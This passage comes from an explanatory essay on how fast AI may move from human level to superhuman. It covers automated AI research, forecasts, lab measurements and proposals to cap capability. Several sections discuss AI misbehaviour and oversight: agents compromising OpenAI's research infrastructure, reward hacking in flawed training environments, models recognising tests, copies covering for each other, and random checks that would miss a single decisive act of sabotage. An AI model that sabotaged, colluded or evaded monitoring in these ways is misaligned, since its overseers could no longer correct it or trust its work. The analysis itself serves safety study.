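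The remaining case is the one in which the developer wins the race alone. If it rates that at 10, it should continue whatever the rival does, since 10 is better than 8 and 3 is better than 0. If it thinks a single winner would be bad even when it is the winner, and rates that at 6, the best choice depends on the chance *p* that the rival will stop. Stopping is better when

8p > 6p + 3(1 − p), or p > 60%

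A developer of this second kind would rather stop at human level, but it will race if it thinks the rival has only an even chance of stopping. Inspections could change its mind by showing that the rival has stopped. They would not persuade a developer that wants to win alone, which would also have to face a penalty for racing. Altman's remarks fit a developer that dislikes a single winner, but one that secretly wanted to win alone would have good reason to say the same thing.

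## How each target affects the pace of capability gains

The dominant company in Altman's third endgame gets ahead by using AI to improve AI. To begin, it only needs a system that can do the work of the people who build AI. Human-level AI should be able to do that, along with most other expert work. A developer that reaches the human-level target therefore also gains a way to reach the superhuman one.

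### How AI research can feed on itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try. Automated AI research means AI systems doing this work.

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and trains a system as good as a typical one of them. It can't quickly hire 10,000 more researchers, but it can run 10,000 copies of the system if it has enough chips. Suppose one of those copies, while looking for better algorithms, finds one that halves the computation each copy needs. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips or use the saving to train a more capable system. Either way, it has a stronger workforce to look for the next improvement.

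Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here means algorithms and data.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Therefore

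time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Progress accelerates when this ratio is below 1, which happens when *r* is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14.3 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
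| Fifth | 24.0 | 7.6 | 3.0 |

When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much effort as the last, so a workforce that has only doubled takes longer to finish it. Progress continues but slows, unless the laboratory buys more chips. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much effort, so the larger workforce finishes sooner.

The formula can't hold forever above the threshold. With *r* at 2, the times in the last column add up to less than 41 months however many rows the table has, so software would become infinitely efficient within that time. Long before that, the software would approach some limit on how much a chip can do, and *r* would fall.

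*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses data on how much past research effort improved AI algorithms, and concludes that the feedback could overcome the diminishing returns. But the value of *r* is uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1.

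It is also hard to tell from the historical data how much of the progress came from researchers, because laboratories hired more of them and bought more chips at the same time. If most of the progress came from the chips, adding millions of AI researchers without adding chips would help much less than these values of *r* suggest.

### Why the human-level stage may be short

A developer that wants only human-level AI might build a system that matches its own researchers, then put copies of it to work on making its product cheaper. This is sensible, and it doesn't sound like a step towards superintelligence.

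But the algorithms that reduce the compute needed to train a human-level system also make a better system possible. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, the developer could train the same system a year later with a tenth of the compute, or use the original amount to train a system that would previously have needed ten times as much. If the AI researchers doubled the pace of progress, that factor would be 100. The developer could choose not to train the better system, but it would have to keep making that choice as the training took less and less compute, and so would anyone who copied its algorithms.

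AI systems that do research will also have uneven skills. By the time their judgement about experiments matches a human researcher's, they will probably program far better than any human. Thousands of copies that work through the night and share what they learn may then outperform the human staff, even if none has better judgement than a typical researcher.

How long AI systems stay near human level at research depends on the pace of progress. If going from a typical AI researcher's level to well above the best one's would take three years at the old pace, it would take 18 months at twice that pace and four and a half months at eight times that pace. A hospital that began testing a human-level system for its billing department might still be testing it when the developer's research system had surpassed every human researcher.

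A developer could keep its AI from speeding up capability gains by not using it for AI research. The developer would still have to watch rivals that do use AI this way, and its own researchers would lose tools they already use every day.

### Forecasts of the gap

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was an influential early attempt to estimate how quickly AI would reach and then surpass human level. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year. The model behind the three-year estimate included increased spending on chips, research into better chips, and improvements in software.

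Davidson and Houlden's later model leaves the chips out and asks what software alone could do once AI can fully automate AI research. The answer depends on three things:

| What the model needs | Range considered |
|---|---|
| How much faster software improves when full automation begins | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, *r*, at that point | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| How much more efficient software could ever become | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

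Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software progress will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software together.

The gap between human-level and broadly superhuman AI doesn't correspond to a fixed number of years, because AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. About three and a half years separated GPT-4, which was roughly average among people who pass the bar exam, from the OpenAI model that solved open problems in mathematics. In mathematics, three years can be enough to go from well below the experts to well above them. Robots improved less at doing laundry over the same period.

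The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, has a shorter gap. In it, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, passes the best AI researchers in the summer and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year. The group estimated that AI research would go 5 times as fast as without AI at the programming milestone, 25 times at the researcher milestone and about 2,000 times at superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers actual progress by November 2026 to be several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the usual name for the feedback loop.)

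These forecasts depend on how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster every researcher would have to work for progress to double in speed. The author guesses about five times, and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight. Anthropic's own estimate implied about 40, which the author thinks greatly understates the effect of speeding up researchers.

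The differences between these estimates compound with each doubling of the pace of progress. If every doubling requires researchers to speed up by the same factor, an eightfold speed-up in progress requires applying that factor three times. Researchers would have to work 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as fast by Redwood's guess, and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's. An eightfold speed-up is also the midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, although their range covers only software. Fully automated research could conceivably supply that much labour, because the AI copies would be fast and numerous. But ten researchers working in parallel rarely achieve as much as one working ten times as fast, because some steps depend on the results of others.

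### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These are real tasks that researchers gave to agents, not a fixed test. For similar figures published in September, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, had an AI agent judge whether each attempt had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated version of this method.

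The success rate can rise without any change in the agents, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the overall rate would be about 36%. If researchers then moved to an even split, it would be 52%. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed. The agents probably improved a great deal, since researchers also delegated more complex work over the year, but nobody can say how much of the doubling came from that improvement.

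The figures are even less informative about choosing research directions. Very little of what the agents wrote in September was high-level planning. The Rundown AI reports that staff OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said that OpenAI's programming agent had helped produce important insights about the first stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

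OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes it as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so that one improvement leads to another. This would be a human-level target in a single field, but that field determines how quickly AI improves in the others. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) includes both the company's account of its progress and a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

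### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

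Leading 26% of the work is different from making research 26% faster. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast

By the same calculation, automating 90% of tasks gives a 10-fold speedup and automating 99% gives a 100-fold speedup, so the last few tasks matter most. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The curve could well flatten before then, because the remaining tasks will be the ones AI finds hardest.

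METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly estimates the pace of capability gains. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results.

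METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

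By the exchange rates above, a pace of 1.7 times corresponds to researchers working 3.5 to 5 times as fast. Few people expected an increase this large. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

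Progress has also sped up before without AI systems doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new method can therefore nearly double the pace by itself. METR's comparison period begins at almost the same time, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the 2024 one. If the recent speed-up came from another new method, it could fade as the method matured, but a speed-up from better AI researchers should continue as those systems improve.

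*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A model that already scores close to 100% on a benchmark has little room to show further improvement.

### Not enough chips for experiments

An AI system that does research still has to test its ideas. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and its human staff propose 300. If 10,000 AI researchers propose 3,000, the laboratory can still run only 100. Those experiments may be better, but the laboratory won't make ten times as much progress. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments.

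Staff at OpenAI seem to feel this shortage. In the company's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their agents, but only 30% of its compute. They apparently value a given share of compute more than the same share of headcount. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If the AI researchers halve the computation for a typical experiment, the laboratory can run 200 a month on the same chips instead of 100. Historically, algorithms have improved the efficiency of both experiments and training runs, so the limit on experiments rises as the research succeeds.

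This works best when small experiments predict results in large models, which they don't always do. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with the size of the training run, so a lab that tested it only in small runs would have badly underestimated it. If the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only at large scale, AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for large experiments.

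AI systems that do AI research will also have to wait for training runs, which can take months. A developer can shorten a run by accepting a less capable model. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since the last run, it could train a much better model in four months, or a somewhat better one in two. A developer that wanted the fastest possible progress might often choose the shorter run, because the improved AI researchers could start work sooner.

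Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though some of METR's evidence on bottlenecks is redacted. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, compute still limits the pace even in the fastest scenario Anthropic describes, full recursive self-improvement. The chip shortage looks like a good argument against progress becoming hundreds of times faster, but a weak one against it becoming two or three times faster.

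### Learning from the world

Researchers can test a change to an algorithm overnight by training a small model and scoring it, but it may take five years to find out whether an AI system's advice on a merger was good. Even then, no one will know what would have happened otherwise.

Automated research could therefore produce superhuman AI researchers well before it produces superhuman management consultants. On this view, AI would go from human-level to superhuman quickly in a few fields and slowly in the rest, and it would become *broadly* superhuman only after surpassing humans in the slower fields too.

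When a capabilities index rises twice as fast, models don't necessarily become useful employees twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test that supports this. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, although Fable and Astra had the two highest scores on its capabilities index.

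People who expect a short gap reply that better algorithms can also learn more from the same experience. A human consultant becomes competent after perhaps fifty projects, so that much experience must be enough for some learners. An AI system could also study the records of thousands of past mergers, or question experts about them. It is uncertain how far these sources can replace first-hand experience, and this probably varies widely between professions.

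### Slow people and organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

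Their argument is mostly about how fast the world changes, but a laboratory can progress quickly even while the world changes slowly. A bank may need three years to approve an AI system for lending decisions. People at an AI company use the tools they build and can adopt a new version the same afternoon. At OpenAI, the median researcher used agents modestly at the start of 2026 and heavily every day by the autumn.

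However, laboratories also face organisational delays. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments, restored it with tighter restrictions, and had to wait while teams reorganised their work. Faster research will probably also produce more results that someone has to check. If developers keep requiring people to approve important steps, those people could become the bottleneck, however capable the agents are.

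Slow adoption by customers can also hold back research indirectly, because developers pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect future revenue. If banks and hospitals take a decade to adopt human-level AI, the money for the largest training runs may arrive late or not at all.

### The same chips, used two ways

A developer that uses its compute to serve human-level systems to many customers has less left for experiments, which slows work on its next model, at least at first. The revenue from those customers can later pay for more chips.

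In an invented example, two developers start with 100 units of chips each. Every unit that serves customers earns enough to buy another half a unit by the following year. One developer uses 80% of its chips for customers and 20% for research, and the other does the reverse.

| | Research chips if 20% go to research | Research chips if 80% go to research |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Year 4 | 55 | 107 |
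| Year 7 | 151 | 142 |

The developer that concentrates on customers has less compute for research than the other developer for six years, and more after that. Wide deployment therefore slows capability gains at first and may speed them up later. But the developer that concentrates on customers might never get ahead, because if it does little research, it will struggle to keep those customers when rivals release better models. If both developers agreed to hold their models at human level, their earnings could last longer, and they would end up with enormous numbers of chips that they could use for research if the agreement failed.

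Deployment also provides some of the experience that laboratories lack. A system that advises 10,000 companies generates records of which advice they follow and, eventually, some of the results. If the companies let the developer train on those records, its models will improve at the kind of work where automated research brings only slow improvement. Money spent on the next model mostly speeds up progress in fields like programming and mathematics, while money spent on deployment helps more in fields like management and medicine.

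The pace depends most on who uses the human-level system and for what. A million copies that answer customers' tax questions do little to advance AI. If the developer uses those copies for AI research instead, it has chosen rapid capability gains, even if it only meant to build human-level AI. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait for new frontier models applies specifically to their use in capabilities research.

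When a developer takes chips away from one research project, they may go to other research instead of to customers. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security for work on Astra-class models, and in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by a further 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total barely changed. A developer that gave up its largest model but kept its research chips would probably use them for other experiments, and some of the results would make the largest model cheaper to build later.

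Outsiders can rarely see how a developer divides its compute. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish the breakdown as one of three measures of the pace of AI development. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

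## Proposals to limit how far AI exceeds people

Competition pushes developers to build AI that exceeds human level, and using AI for AI research could help them do so quickly. In late 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed ways to restrain developers, and others had already proposed stricter ones. The proposals differ in what they measure, who checks the result, and how much a developer loses if it complies and its rivals don't.

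### Why human level might be a safer place to stop

People can check the work of a system that is about as capable as they are. Suppose an electricity company asks an AI system to rewrite the rules for controlling its power lines. If the system is at human level, the company's engineers can follow its reasoning and find most of the mistakes. A broadly superhuman system might propose switching off a healthy line at 3 a.m. every night. It may have found a saving that no engineer would have noticed, made a mistake, or learned a goal in training that the company doesn't share. The engineers can run simulations to find out which, but these cover only the situations they thought to include.

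This argument is weaker for tasks whose results are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found. Oversight would probably fail first on work that has no check of this kind, such as long-term plans or advice on how to train the next AI system.

If a human-level system turns against its users, they at least face a familiar kind of opponent, whereas nobody has experience with one that is far better at everything. Banks, for example, have long used audits and divided responsibilities to catch dishonest employees who are about as clever as their colleagues.

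A developer that stops at human level could also use its systems to research alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. OpenAI based its Superalignment programme on this idea in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the programme, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. They planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, give it a great deal of compute, and solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

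In the team's best-known experiment, a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples for GPT-4, to simulate people supervising something smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The programme lasted less than a quarter of its planned four years, so its end is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than about whether the idea could work.

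A built-in difficulty with the idea is that a system that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more capable. A developer has to keep choosing the first use over the second. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the view of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI progress can be steered but developers have mostly steered it towards recursive self-improvement.

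### Ten thousand human-level workers

Human-level systems may be hard to oversee too, because a developer can run many of them at high speed. In OpenAI's study of office work, an expert needed 109 minutes to check a task that took a professional 404 minutes to complete. If a company ran 10,000 copies of a human-level system and each completed ten such tasks a day, checking all 100,000 results would take nearly 23,000 experts working eight hours a day.

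With about 230 people, the company could check a random 1% of the results. Suppose that one result in 10,000 contains deliberate sabotage, which makes ten a day, and that a checker always recognises it. The chance of catching at least one on a given day is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

The chance of detection over 30 days is about 95%, so random checks would probably expose a system that misbehaves regularly, though perhaps only after a few hundred acts of sabotage. They would miss a single decisive act 99% of the time.

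Identical copies are also easier to check in one way, because if one sabotages its work, the company has reason to suspect all the others and can stop them together. The company can also use AI to do some of the checking. It would want to use a different model that it has more reason to trust, because copies of the same model may overlook the same faults or cover for each other.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, counts speed and the number of systems working together as part of what makes AI superhuman. He warns of systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human group. If that is right, a developer that stops at human level for safety also has to limit how many copies it runs, how fast they work, and whether they do AI research.

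### OpenAI's shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to set the limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

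Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A finance minister could lose control in this way to a brilliant and loyal adviser. If the minister couldn't follow the adviser's reasoning but had always done well by agreeing, after a few years the adviser would in effect be setting the budget, although nobody had decided that this should happen.

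A limit relative to people could work like this:

highest permitted capability = human ability + permitted margin

Suppose people score 100 on some scale and developers may build systems that score up to 20 points higher. If AI tools then raise people's scores to 130, the limit rises from 120 to 150, even though safety methods haven't improved. Whether the higher limit is reasonable depends on whether people can check a more capable system. Engineers can do so if using AI has helped them understand power lines better, but not if they score 130 because a tool gives them the answers.

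Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to those that don't. The post does say that this limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman also linked the plan to an accord at the White House in which developers agreed to establish safety standards.

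### How well a model predicts text

As a shared measure of progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose that for three tokens in a row these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Then

log-perplexity = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39

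perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They are for models after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures the models' scores on some of its own code that it keeps out of the training data. The last two columns of the table convert the scores into perplexity and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token.

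| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences in how well models predict tokens can correspond to large differences in capability. A model that gives the correct token a typical probability of 37% could hold a conversation, and one that gives it 47% could, with further training, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Any model can predict many of the easy tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, so the remaining improvement comes from tokens that require some understanding of what the program does.

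Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but expects that today's methods of auditing models will work less well there and that models will recognise more often that someone is testing them. Developers should therefore commit not to cross a first limit until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki said in an interview quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

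There may not be much time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, a developer would lower log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, this would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. The recent line covers less than a year, so the estimates based on it are rough.

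One advantage of basing a limit on log-perplexity is that developers can forecast it fairly well from model size and the amount of data, so they would know in advance whether a training run was likely to exceed the limit. Such a limit also accounts for improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute misses. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls log-perplexity a natural metric for such limits, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

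### Problems with the measure

The scale has no mark for human ability, which is a problem for a limit meant to be relative to people. Even small language models from several years ago predicted text better than people do, though they were worse at almost everything else. Setting the limit therefore requires working out which scores correspond to which abilities. In a response to the chart that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

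Comparing developers is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose one developer divides a passage into 130 tokens and its model scores 0.76 per token, for a total of 98.8. If a second developer divides the same passage into 160 tokens and its model predicts the passage equally well, its score is 98.8 ÷ 160 = 0.62. The second model would seem to be far beyond Pachocki's danger zone. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right. Dividing the total by the number of characters, for instance, would remove the difference.

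Each developer tests its models on its own private code, which is a harder problem to fix. If OpenAI's code is more repetitive than Anthropic's, OpenAI's models will score better for that reason alone. A public test text would be the same for everyone, but developers could train on it. An outside body could keep a secret text and run the test itself, but developers would have to give it access to their unfinished models.

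The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that OpenAI's chart shows general progress, because the test consists of code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz thinks the recent acceleration is probably real, but OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and called the proposal valuable, but argued that log-perplexity has three drawbacks as a limit.

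One objection to a limit on log-perplexity is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests of finished models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the index and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it is the weaker model.

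Kaplan also thinks a developer could make its score worse with almost no loss of useful skills. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, however capable the model was. That cheat would be easy to spot, but a developer might change the training in subtler ways that worsen prediction but barely affect useful skills. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

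Kaplan's last objection is that if developers can't improve the first stage of training, they will do more reinforcement learning, and that this is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In an environment with a badly written test, for example, a model can earn its reward by cheating on the test. A limit that pushed developers towards more of this training could make models riskier at a given level of capability.

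Kaplan would therefore also track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a developer can measure most of them only after training the model. Log-perplexity seems more useful as an early warning, with the other measures used to decide whether the developer may go on.

### What a cap would have slowed

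Ivanov tested how much models improve when log-perplexity stays the same. The test used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov corrected for differences in how they divide text into tokens, then fitted an equation of the form

capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Capability here is the model's score on Epoch AI's index. The coefficient *c* shows how much a later model gains over an earlier one that predicts text equally well. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. Therefore

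6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%

If the same pattern held at the frontier, a cap on log-perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, so improvements that would otherwise take two years would take just under four. The confidence interval for the capped pace runs from 35% to 75% of the uncapped pace, so the same improvements could take from 2.7 to 5.7 years. Ivanov notes that halving the pace is better than nothing and could even be the right amount.

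The result didn't depend much on whether Ivanov measured log-perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which somewhat eases Ord's concern. As Ivanov says, it is less certain that the result applies to the leading developers. None of the companies that built these 19 models faced a cap. If they had a cap, companies would move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, so capability at a fixed score would probably rise faster than it did in the test.

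However, many open-weight developers train on answers from stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from leaders whose own log-perplexity was falling. A cap that held the leaders back would leave these developers less to copy. "At most halve" is therefore a reasonable guess rather than a proven upper limit.

OpenAI's history suggests that a cap could sometimes do even less. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being nearly three years apart, and almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages of training. A cap set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed most of the rest. Since early 2026, the first stage of training has been improving quickly again, so a cap would slow OpenAI more now than it would have then.

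### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legally binding "speed limit" on AI development, and Anthropic has begun to slow down without one. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

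A waiting period is easy to define and doesn't require deciding which score is dangerous. Unlike a cap on capability, it also directly addresses research use. But 14 days is short. If a new model would make research 10% faster than the previous one does, the company would lose only about 1.4 days of progress by waiting two weeks to use it. The wait is more valuable as time to test the model before it influences its successor, and Kaplan suggests combining it with his proposed measures.

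The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, the chips can do other work, and rivals have made no matching promise. A delay by one company therefore does little to change when someone first has such a model, since that depends mostly on the other companies.

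### Gates and inspections

Aguirre wants governments to stop developers well before the point where OpenAI would start negotiating thresholds. Governments would close the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. Systems with only one or two of these traits would remain legal. AlphaFold, for example, is far better than people in its field but isn't general, and a general assistant that needs constant supervision isn't autonomous. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and expects them to deliver most of the benefits in medicine and science.

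A general system is hard to keep from becoming autonomous, since a user can write software that feeds its answers back to it as new instructions. Aguirre's plan therefore also relies on hard caps on computation for both training and operation. The cap on operation addresses the problem of the ten thousand workers by limiting how many copies run and how fast. Security features in AI chips would help enforce both caps, much as a phone blocks unauthorised software. Only a handful of companies make the chips, so governments would have a manageable number of places to intervene.

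Aguirre would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would be shielded from this rule. Unlike the other proposals, this one would give cautious developers a commercial advantage, at least in countries that adopted it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research, because the four expect such a system to lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. People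 could keep using existing AI.

The agreement sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

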